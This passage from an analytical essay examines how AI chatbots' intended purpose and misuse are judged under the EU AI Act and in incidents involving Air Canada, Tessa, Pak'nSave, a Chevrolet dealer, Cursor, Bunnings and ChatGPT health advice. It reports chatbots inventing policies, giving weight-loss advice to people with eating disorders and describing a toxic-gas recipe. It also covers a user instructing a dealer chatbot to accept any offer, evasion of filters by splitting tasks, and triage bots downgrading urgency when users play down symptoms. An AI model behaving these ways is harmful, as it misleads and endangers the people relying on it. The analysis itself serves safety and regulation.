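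Abel Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, calls this line of argument a strawman. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission independent advice and also includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Dantas argues that paragraph 12 applies when a company presents a system as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the high-risk uses, and that capability alone does not make a system high-risk. The company can comply with the rules for the high-risk parts, comply for the whole system, or build a version that actually excludes those uses, but it cannot sell an unrestricted product and skip the obligations.

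Dantas has the better reading of the text. BSA's paper says a provider must consistently *prevent* every high-risk use, but the draft's test is whether the provider's materials consistently limit or exclude such uses. Elsewhere the Commission says that a system for assessing business tenders is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of assessing an offer from a self-employed person, which would make little sense if capability were the test.

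BSA's proposed deletion might also achieve less than BSA hopes, because the rule about broadly presented systems is in the preceding sentence and would remain. But BSA is right that the sentence it wants to delete doesn't distinguish well between products. Any capable assistant can rank CVs, and after a few years of recruiters trying it, that use is clearly foreseeable.

How many products the rule would cover therefore depends mostly on how companies sell them. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for areas such as human resources, recruitment and public-sector decisions. A clause in their terms may not exempt them. Another law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), infers from the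 draft's examples that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk rules broadly. The industry's prediction could therefore be roughly right at first, but companies could change that by marketing their products differently, which would not work under a true capability test.

### Can a company really block CV ranking?

Dantas also argues that companies can restrict their models' capabilities, because they already do. ChatGPT presumably learned a good deal about explosives from its training data, but OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

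This shows that companies can restrict some uses, but CV ranking is harder to restrict. Bomb-making answers are dangerous because of the information they contain, which a model or filter can often detect whoever is asking. Few people have a good reason to want that information, so refusing too often does little harm. Determined users still sometimes get around these refusals.

An assistant ranks CVs by comparing them with a set of criteria, much as it would compare builders' quotes or holiday cottages, so nothing in the ranked list looks dangerous. Whether the comparison is high-risk depends on who asks and what they do with the answer. A jobseeker who pastes in a CV and a job advertisement and asks "how well do I match?" wants almost the same analysis as a recruiter deciding whom to reject. Blocking both would deny the jobseeker useful help, but the assistant cannot block only the recruiter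 unless it knows which of them is asking.

A recruiter can also split up the task. Instead of requesting a ranking, they could ask for each applicant's strengths and weaknesses in separate conversations, call the applicants "profiles", and compare the answers. Each request might look like a summary. Under the draft, this would still count as candidate evaluation if the results influence who makes the shortlist, but a filter that checks one conversation at a time could easily miss it.

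Still, many recruiters would not hide what they are doing. If someone uploads 40 CVs and types "rank these for the warehouse job", the system has enough information to refuse. The company could also leave out recruitment templates, offer no connection to applicant databases and tell its sales staff not to pursue recruitment agencies. These measures would not stop a persistent user, but together they would make the exclusion much more credible than a clause in the terms.

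Paragraph 12 may not require any technical block. Its wording is about how a company describes and positions its product, whereas Dantas wants a version that "genuinely fences those uses off". A refusal would help the company in any case, because it makes the use less feasible and backs up the written limits. If the Commission expects blocks, it should say how reliable they need to be. No company could make them perfect, so BSA's objection would be strong if the Commission required that.

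### Does the user decide what the product is for?

DLA Piper's article argues instead that the customer, not the provider, defines a general-purpose assistant's intended purpose "in the regulatory sense", because the customer decides what to do with it. The customer may then have to take on the provider's duties. On this reading, our software company would face little regulatory risk from recruiters using its assistant.

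The Act's definition makes this hard to accept, because it refers to the use that the *provider* intends. The timing is also a problem, because the draft requires the provider to assess the intended use before putting a system on the market, when it may have no customers. DLA Piper itself says that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them. That presumption would be pointless if only users could define the purpose.

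The firm is right that a customer can become responsible by changing a system's purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. It also takes them on if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Putting its own name on a high-risk system has the same effect, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.

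Suppose the software company now excludes candidate screening everywhere, and a recruitment agency subscribes and ranks CVs anyway. The agency has arguably changed the purpose. BSA would count any high-risk use by a customer as a change of purpose. But then a shop manager who once pasted three CVs into the assistant could make the shop the provider of a high-risk AI system, which seems disproportionate. A saved procedure that the whole agency follows looks much more like a new purpose than one careless request does.

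The draft does not say when a customer that modifies a system's intended purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, has asked the Commission to specify this, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

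The agency would also struggle to carry out its new duties, because it would have to assess the risks of a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The exclusion that keeps the software company outside the high-risk rules may also release it from its duty under Article 25 to help the agency. In practice, the agency should stop ranking candidates with the assistant. Applicants would have little protection if the agency kept doing so and no regulator noticed.

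If the software company's own advertisements instead made the assistant high-risk from the start, the agency is using it for one of its intended purposes and has changed nothing. The software company therefore remains the provider, and the agency is only a deployer in the Act's narrow sense. BSA complains that the draft would split responsibility between the original company and the customer, but in this example the wording of Article 25 seems to leave only one provider at a time.

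That could fail if the software company gets the classification wrong. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. If the company wrongly decides that its assistant is not high-risk, it might cite Article 25 to argue that the agency turned it into a high-risk system, and the agency might cite the advertisements in response. A regulator should probably go by the correct classification, since otherwise a company could pass its duties to its customers by making a mistake.

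BSA has a stronger case when customers combine several products. Suppose the assistant only extracts work histories from CVs and the agency connects it to separate software that scores them. Paragraph 75 of the draft would treat the combination as a single high-risk system, partly to stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking pieces. BSA fears that the maker of the extraction tool would become responsible for something the agency built. The paragraph doesn't specify who the provider of the combination is, but the final version could name the business that combined the products as the provider.

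### Where the draft stands

Sources disagree about when the consultation on the draft closed because the Commission moved the deadline. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the law firm William Fry, gave 23 June, while DLA Piper gave 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a software vendor, the Commission extended the original June deadline by a month. The Commission's form, which BSA completed on 15 July, still described a five-week consultation from 19 May but gave 23 July as the last day.

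Secure Privacy says the Commission has promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers the November meetings of the Advisory Forum and of the AI Board, the Act's body for national governments, but mentions no adoption at either.

The Commission could therefore still drop paragraph 12. If it does, a company that advertises its assistant for ranking CVs would still have trouble calling that use misuse, because the Act itself counts advertising when defining a product's intended purpose. But a company that sold its assistant for any purpose, without naming particular uses, could again argue that recruitment was never part of the assistant's intended purpose.

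## Company chatbots with a narrow job: Air Canada, Tessa and a supermarket recipe bot

Most companies that put a chatbot on their website give it one job, such as answering questions about flights or suggesting dinners, so its intended purpose is easy to state. But customers can usually type whatever they like. Three of the best-known failures of such chatbots date from 2022 and 2023. Afterwards, one organisation in effect blamed the chatbot itself, another blamed its supplier and the third blamed the users.

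### Air Canada: a correct use and a wrong answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. Moffatt asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in their immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

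This was wrong. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

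The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to prove that:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it had made the statement negligently
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- Moffatt had lost money as a result.

Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers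 should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. It calculated the damages by subtracting the likely cost of two bereavement fares from what Moffatt had paid. (Two $10 slips in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20, since the decision's own figures give a difference of $670.88.)

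Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never submitted the relevant passage, so the tribunal left open whether such terms could be a defence. The case remains a standard reference. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article on a payments-industry news site, dates companies' legal exposure for policies their chatbots invent to this ruling.

PYMNTS also says the chatbot made up the refund rule, the way AI models do when they lack an answer, but an employee may have written a misleading script. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The customer could not have told which had happened, and the tribunal did not need to know.

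In the device makers' scheme, Moffatt's conduct was correct use. The chatbot was there to answer questions about fares, and Moffatt asked one and followed the answer. Air Canada's argument about the link implies that Moffatt made a use error by not clicking it. Even if that were right, the airline should have planned for that error, and the link was only safety information. A better design would have shown customers the policy page's text whenever they asked about refunds.

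Answering the customer's question was the chatbot's job, so the Air Canada case doesn't involve misuse, and it doesn't matter whether the company could have predicted the question.

### Tessa: a tested chatbot that changed

Tessa began as a much more careful project. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St Louis and other universities built it to help prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, helped fund the work. X2AI, a mental health chatbot company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. Tessa used scripted replies to lead each user through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as exercise, critical comments and the ideal of thinness.

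Tessa still responded badly to some free text. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, described how it handled 52,129 typed comments from 2,409 people. When Tessa asked users to set a small goal for healthy eating, one typed "Don't eat", and the chatbot told them to pat themselves on the back for their hard work. Another user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa's answer began "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

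The researchers had written these replies for the answers they expected. When they found such problems in the transcripts, they replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. They also used software to detect whether a comment was positive or negative and pick a suitable reply. Reading the transcripts took them at most 60 hours over six months. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, after many of the changes, they found only a few minor errors. They still advised developers to keep reviewing a chatbot after finishing it, because any later change might introduce new faults.

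The team also tested whether Tessa worked, in a trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder who either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list (*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, 2021). After three months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group, but the effect was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was nearly the same after six months. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.4 times as high in the chatbot group at three months and 2.1 times as high at six. The researchers found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women had absorbed the ideal of thinness.

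This is better evidence than most company chatbots have, but it applies only to the scripted version and to women at risk of an eating disorder. The study's screening survey turned away anyone who already seemed to have one and referred them elsewhere, including to NEDA's telephone helpline.

In spring 2023 NEDA decided to close that helpline after more than 20 years. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers the charity would "begin to pivot" towards AI-assisted technology, with Tessa as the automated resource. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Still, the people the researchers had sent from Tessa to the helpline now had an obvious reason to try Tessa.

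Sharon Maxwell, a consultant on eating disorders who had struggled with one for years, tried Tessa in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its reply included resources on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, the chatbot recommended a rate of weight loss, a daily calorie limit and a calorie deficit. Maxwell explained that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder, though such advice might look harmless to most people. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.

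#### Who changed it, and who knew

Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, told Michigan Public that the company had upgraded its systems in 2022. The upgrade added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose new replies. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

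Whoever is right, the trial had tested a different product from the one NEDA was now offering. The researchers had chosen prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for people with these problems. A device maker would have treated such a change as a new user interface and considered testing it with users again.

NEDA had also had warnings. In October 2022 it forwarded Cass screenshots of Tessa telling Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws attributed that advice to the script rather than to the new generative feature, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, denied that her team had written it. Rauws said that NEDA reported a second bad answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant. NEDA could not vouch for Tessa's replies because it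 could not establish who had written them.

Thompson gave another explanation in an email to the news site VentureBeat, whose report is in the AI Incident Database. She said that none of Tessa's 5,289 users had encountered anything like the weight-loss advice before, and that Cass had noticed unusual activity which suggested that malicious people or bots were attacking the chatbot. An attack might explain some strange transcripts, but it does not explain Maxwell's, because Maxwell asked the most obvious question for an eating disorders chatbot and then asked for details.

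Some researchers doubt that Tessa was ever really rule-based. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points to the software that judged the tone of comments, and cites the reply about "great qualities" as a sign of the risk. But Chan and colleagues, who did describe Tessa as a hybrid, blamed that reply on a script that did not fit the comment, and used the tone-detecting software to help correct it. For safety, it matters more whether the software picks from replies that experts have read or composes new ones. The scripted Tessa could choose the wrong reply from its list, but specialists could read the whole list and remove anything that resembled a diet plan.

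#### Who the users were

NEDA's announcements suggested that Tessa's purpose included supporting people with eating disorders. If it did, Maxwell's conversation was correct use. If Tessa was still meant only for prevention, use by people who were already ill would be misuse in the engineers' sense. That misuse would be highly foreseeable, because NEDA exists to help these people and had just closed their helpline.

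Under either reading, NEDA needed to plan for users with eating disorders, as device makers would in the use specification. A generic wellness chatbot could give the general public the same diet tips with much less risk, so a test on ordinary adults might have missed the problem. NEDA's testers would have had to ask the chatbot about food and weight and have a specialist judge the answers.

Some developers have kept using scripted chatbots. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of a rule-based chatbot they designed for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Tessa's screening had excluded people who were already seeking treatment.

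### Pak'nSave's recipe bot and the "small minority"

In mid-2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, which invented recipes for leftovers. Customers typed in a few ingredients, and the bot produced a recipe that used only those (Newshub, 2023). The NZ Herald reported that the company hoped the bot would help households save money and waste less food.

The political commentator Liam Hehir asked the supermarket's recipe bot for a recipe using water and two household cleaning products. The bot returned a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced a toxic gas. Next Nature, a Dutch design and technology magazine, reported that the bot recommended serving the drink cold and described it as refreshing, without mentioning that the gas can damage the lungs or kill. Other people obtained recipes for a sandwich spread with ant poison and a stew of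 human flesh.

A spokesperson replied that "a small minority" had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". The parent company, Foodstuffs North Island, told Gizmodo that customers had generated more than 35,000 recipes and that the bot had several safeguards. One was a notice that no human had reviewed the recipes and that Pak'nSave did not guarantee that a meal was "suitable for consumption".

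The company was right about the users' intentions. Hehir and the people who copied the joke knew they were not entering food. They wanted to see what the bot would do, and they were in little danger because they did not plan to drink the result. The company was probably also right that there were few of them.

The small size of the minority is a weak defence, though. If one recipe in a thousand contained something poisonous, the bot would already have produced 35 such recipes. A recipe for poison gas also ranks about as high as a recipe can on the device makers' test of severity. And a recipe can reach people who did not ask for it. A teenager might see a screenshot and try it, or a child might play with the bot on a parent's tablet.

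Some people could also enter something poisonous without realising it. A gardener with too much rhubarb might type "rhubarb leaves", which are toxic, and take the bot's confident recipe as a sign that they are edible. That would be a use error, and it exposes a flaw in the company's explanation, because the bot is most dangerous to people who use it as intended but don't know that an ingredient is poisonous. People who enter poison on purpose generally know not to eat it.

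Pak'nSave sells cleaning products as well as food, and its recipe bot accepted anything customers typed. People routinely test new chatbots with absurd requests and post the results, so someone was almost certain to try an inedible ingredient within days. A developer could have foreseen this in an afternoon.

Hehir's conduct does not fit the categories of IEC 62366-1 well. It was not a use error, because he was deliberately looking for an absurd result and more or less got it. It was not abnormal use either, because abnormal use has to be beyond the maker's reasonable control. It fits more easily under ISO 14971, as foreseeable misuse. Whether Pak'nSave should have prevented it then depends mainly on what prevention would have cost.

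### What a list of ingredients would have done

A recipe bot for leftovers needs only the names of foods, not free text. Pak'nSave presumably already has a product catalogue that separates groceries from cleaning products, and it could have turned the food section into a list of permitted ingredients. When a customer typed "chic", the page would offer "chicken" and "chickpeas", and the customer would pick one. The software would refuse anything not on the list before it reached the AI model.

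A list of permitted items works much better here than a list of banned ones. To ban every dangerous product, Pak'nSave would have to think of each chemical, brand name and misspelling, and anything it forgot would get through. If it forgot to permit an ingredient such as pūhā, a leafy green that Māori cooks use, customers would only have to leave it out until someone added it to the list.

The list would have to be fairly specific, accepting "rhubarb stalks" but not every phrase containing "rhubarb". It would not prevent recipes that undercook chicken or combine ingredients badly, because the model would still write the method. Those risks need rules about cooking times or a check of the finished recipe. But the list would have stopped the recipes involving gas, ant poison and human flesh, cheaply and with little loss of usefulness, and it would count as safe design in the order of risk controls.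 The company instead relied on a notice that a recipe may not be fit to eat, which contradicts the purpose of a recipe bot.

Pak'nSave seems to have restricted the input after the publicity. When TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, later entered fabric conditioner, biscuits and mint leaves, the bot rejected the request because of invalid or vague ingredients. The same reporters still got a sensible chicken pasta recipe from ordinary groceries, so the company could reject a household chemical without closing the bot. A single rejection doesn't establish how reliable the new check was, or whether it used a list.

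Restricting the input only helps against requests that the company does not want. Air Canada could have offered its customers a menu of topics, but "bereavement fares" would have been on it, and Moffatt would have received the same wrong answer. Restricting the input also inconveniences users more as the chatbot's job becomes more varied. Few people would mind choosing their vegetables from a list, but somebody with an eating disorder may need to describe a problem in their own words. For Tessa, it was better to restrict the output, as the researchers had originally done.

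### A car for one dollar

A prank at a Californian car dealer in December 2023 looks similar to the one in New Zealand. Chevrolet of Watsonville had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on its website to give customers information. A programmer named White noticed the ChatGPT label and wanted to see "how general it was", Futurism reported. White asked the chatbot for some code, and it wrote it.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, another user, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. Bakke then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer did not honour the deal.

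This was deliberate and, by late 2023, easy to predict. But it threatened nobody's health or safety, and the only possible victim was the dealer. Duties to plan for misuse exist mainly to protect people other than the company that takes the risk. A company may therefore reasonably decide how much to spend on protecting its own reputation and prices, but it should have less freedom when its chatbot could give a customer a poisonous recipe.

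*Moffatt* also does not suggest that Bakke should have got the car. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the airline's answer, whereas Bakke had dictated the words "legally binding". A shopper who honestly asked the price and got a plausible but wrong figure would have a much better claim.

Fullpath, the chatbot's supplier, reacted quickly. When The Autopian, a car website, tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the story broke, they refused questions unrelated to cars. That restriction would have stopped White's request for code, but it might not have stopped Bakke, because a dealer's chatbot should discuss buying a Tahoe. The dealer could better prevent false offers by taking every price from its stock list and giving the chatbot no power to agree to a sale.

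### The same failures with newer models

More recent company chatbots have made similar mistakes. In 2025, Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, began logging users out when they switched between devices. One user asked customer support why, and an AI agent that signed itself "Sam" answered that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a "core security feature", according to eWeek, but no such policy existed. Fortune quoted a security executive who compared the incident to Air Canada's case.

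A failure at Bunnings, Australia's best-known hardware chain, was potentially more dangerous. The company had added an AI assistant to its website to help customers find products and to answer questions about the company and do-it-yourself jobs. A customer in Queensland asked how to replace the plug on an extension cord. Harry Booth reported for an Australian retail news site that the assistant responded with six steps. In Queensland, only a licensed electrician may legally do this work.

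The steps may have been technically sound, but this customer should not have been following them. Under Queensland law, an individual who does unlicensed electrical work risks a penalty of up to 40,000 Australian dollars, and much more if the work exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. *Don't do your own electrical work*, a page from the state's Electrical Safety Office, warns that a fault may stay hidden for some time. The person hurt may therefore be someone who plugs in the cord a year later.

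Bunnings could hardly have had clearer notice that people would want to do this job themselves:

- In a September 2024 campaign, the Electrical Safety Office (2024) named replacing the plug on an extension lead among the jobs that people should leave to an electrician.
- Bunnings Workshop, the company's own advice forum, had listed the same job as work for a licensed electrician before the assistant gave its answer.
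- Shops in Queensland generally have to display "Don't DIY" signs when they sell plugs and sockets for extension cords, as WorkSafe Queensland's *Don't DIY warning signs* explains. The rule covers online sales too, according to ABLIS's *Electrical equipment 'Don't DIY' warning signs*, a government guide for businesses.

The customer, like Moffatt, used the chatbot correctly, because Bunnings had invited questions about DIY and the customer asked one. It would have been illegal for the customer to fit the plug, but a layperson with instructions from a hardware shop would have had little reason to suspect that. Bunnings therefore could not have defended itself by calling the question misuse.

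Bunnings replied to Booth that any AI model carries a small risk of an incorrect or unexpected answer. It changed the assistant to refer all questions about electrical, plumbing and other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson, and put a notice to the same effect above the chat box. The referral is a sensible protective measure because it does not depend on the assistant identifying which state the customer lives in. It will probably also turn away some people with harmless questions. For example, the forum's list of jobs that are not electrical work includes replacing the drive belt in a washing machine, which a cautious filter could easily mistake for electrical work. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a shop, given the danger of a badly wired plug.

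The Cursor and Bunnings cases show that the pattern has persisted, at least for ordinary questions that a company should have expected. They do not show how common such failures are, because nobody counts the good answers to compare them with the bad ones that journalists report. Bunnings said that most feedback on its assistant had been positive, which could well be true. Better models may make fewer mistakes overall and still make this kind, since a model can give correct instructions for wiring a plug without taking account of a rule that applies in one state. A company can deal with that only by looking for rare but dangerous requests before its customers make them.

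Australia's consumer authority warned in 2025 that companies may face enforcement action and large penalties if AI-generated answers mislead consumers, according to Inside Retail (2026). The article applies the same principle to safety advice.

On 4 April 2026 Bunnings launched an assistant called Buddy. Its press release, *Meet Buddy* (2026), promised "practical, expert advice" like that of its staff. But Buddy's terms say that its DIY guidance "does not constitute advice" and that customers rely on it at their own risk, except where Australian consumer law gives them rights that no contract can remove. A customer who has heard that Buddy is an expert is unlikely to read those terms first. If Buddy gives dangerous instructions, Bunnings will find it hard to argue that the customer was wrong to trust them.

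## People treating themselves on a chatbot's advice

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself by using sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded by citing the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week, so OpenAI can clearly predict this use. It is less clear whether a use this common still counts as misuse.

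### The man who gave up chloride

The man had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, was bad for him, and was surprised that the advice he found was only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting chloride out of his diet. He read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and bought sodium bromide online.

Many medicines for insomnia and anxiety once contained bromide. In the early twentieth century, bromide poisoning, or bromism, may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. It became much rarer after the FDA phased out bromide between 1975 and 1989, so few doctors today would think of it first.

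The man initially told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood tests showed a chloride level of 126 mmol/L, well above the normal range of 98 to 108, although he had been avoiding chloride. His sodium was normal at 141 and his bicarbonate was high at 36. His "anion gap", which is sodium minus both chloride and bicarbonate and is normally positive, was −21.

That result suggested the chloride reading was wrong. The laboratory measured chloride with an electrode that gives falsely high readings when the blood contains a lot of bromide. The doctors consulted poison specialists and concluded that bromism was the most likely cause. A separate test eventually found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range.

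During his first day in hospital, the man became more paranoid and began to hallucinate, seeing and hearing things. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He recovered over three weeks with fluids, minerals and an antipsychotic drug, and was still well without the drug two weeks after he went home. He also had several vitamin deficiencies from an extremely restrictive diet, so the bromide was only one part of a risky regime he had largely designed himself.

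### What ChatGPT may have told him

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They think he used version 3.5 or 4.0, based on the dates. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context matters, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They suspect that what the man read about bromide concerned another purpose, such as cleaning.

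A device maker would need the missing conversation to classify the man's conduct. If he asked what to put on his food and ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide, he followed a wrong answer, much as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot. If he asked a general chemistry question and applied the answer to his diet, his mistake was closer to a use error, because the answer might have been fine for a cleaning product.

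In both cases, it would have helped if ChatGPT had asked what the chloride was for, as the three authors presume a medical professional would. Answering would take the user a few seconds, and the question would rarely annoy anyone with a legitimate reason for their request.

According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI's spokesperson cited the exclusion of diagnosis and treatment, and a separate term against relying on the output as a sole source. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that the company was also working to reduce the risks and train its products to suggest professional advice. A company can regard a use as misuse and still try to make it safer, and ISO 14971 requires device makers to do so when the misuse is predictable.

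### Testing the conversation as well as the model

A model that answers medical questions well in a test may still fail the people who use it. Patients leave out symptoms, ask the wrong question or misunderstand the answer. A device maker would therefore want to test the whole exchange, including what the person types and what they do next.

Many tests of chatbots do not involve real users. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested whether models could judge from a single message how urgently someone needed psychiatric care. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised the emergency in all 28 of its responses to the most urgent cases, but chose the right level of urgency in only 23 of its other 84 responses. The older GPT-4o also recognised every emergency and got 19 of the other 84 right. In most of the errors, the models seem to have recommended more urgent care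 than the case required.

These results are reassuring for emergencies, but they come from only 28 responses, and the study's confidence interval is compatible with a model that misses about 12% of emergencies. The test also stopped after one answer, whereas a worried person will usually reply.

*SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test how medical triage chatbots already in service respond as a conversation continues, over more than 5,000 turns in several languages. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma, a model trained for medicine. They identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding any medical information, the chatbot treated the case as less urgent and closed the conversation without further action.

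Suppose a mother describes a child with a fever and a stiff neck, and the chatbot tells her to take him to hospital. She answers, "He's probably just tired." The child's symptoms haven't changed, but the chatbot may now give her the reassurance she was hoping for. Parents say such things because they are frightened or don't want to make a fuss, and a device maker would treat this as ordinary human behaviour that the design has to withstand.

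Instructions to the model were not enough to fix the problem. *SIM-UT* traces several of the failures to the surrounding software that routed each message, and that software needed structural changes. A deployer that builds a health service on somebody else's model may have to fix faults that the model's maker cannot see. One sensible change would be to keep an emergency warning in place until the user provides new medical facts.

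Complaints would probably not reveal this fault. The study cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which people rated flattering or agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy. A user who has just played down a symptom is likely to welcome an answer that agrees. The FDA advises device makers to check their complaint files for known problems, but a chatbot company that relied on user ratings might conclude that its most dangerous conversations had gone well.

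Tests with simulated users cannot show how often real patients talk themselves out of going to hospital, or whether they would have gone anyway. The form of a test can also change its result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues this about consumer health AI, and it had no human participants either. A failure rate from any of these tests is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among ChatGPT's users. The tests are better for finding faults, and the FDA also uses its tests with 15 people per group for that purpose.

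### A health product that is not for treatment

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for a small group of users on 7 January 2026. They could connect their medical records and fitness apps for the chatbot to take into account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) gave a daily figure of more than 40 million.

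The announcement stated that Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also offered help with understanding test results and "advice on how to approach your diet and workout routine", which covers the subject that the man who took sodium bromide had wanted advice on.

By July the weekly figure had risen to more than 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the product's release to adults across the United States. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals, and it encouraged people to discuss medical decisions with their own provider. It left out the earlier sentence about diagnosis and treatment.

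Early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside ChatGPT's special health section, for instance while planning meals. OpenAI therefore let the chatbot use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. This was convenient for users, but it made it harder to treat health as a separate product with its own purpose and safeguards.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for users. Its 2025 usage policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT kept answering such questions, although Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported that many users thought the rule meant it would stop. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* interpreted the wording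 as a way to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, who runs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told the outlet that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their doctor.

The version in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, is narrower. It bans customers from making or supplying AI tools that give other people individual advice that only licensed professionals may give, unless such a professional is suitably involved. A company that sells a symptom checker built on OpenAI's model could break this rule, but a patient who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms apparently does not, because the patient is not offering a tool to anyone.

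Some common uses now look like this:

| What someone does | OpenAI's position in 2026 | Likely category for a device maker |
|---|---|---|
| Connects blood tests and asks what has changed | Advertises it | Correct use |
| Asks for advice on diet | Advertises it | Correct use |
| Asks how to come off a prescribed drug | Described Health as not intended for treatment | Foreseeable misuse |
| Sells an app that gives tailored medical advice without a clinician | Prohibits it | Foreseeable misuse by another business |

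A user may move from the first row to the third in a single message. Someone who asks "How's my cholesterol trending?", one of OpenAI's own examples, may hear that it has fallen and then ask whether they can stop taking their tablets. The second question asks for treatment advice rather than information, which is outside the product's intended purpose, but few patients would notice the change.

### When a popular use stops being misuse

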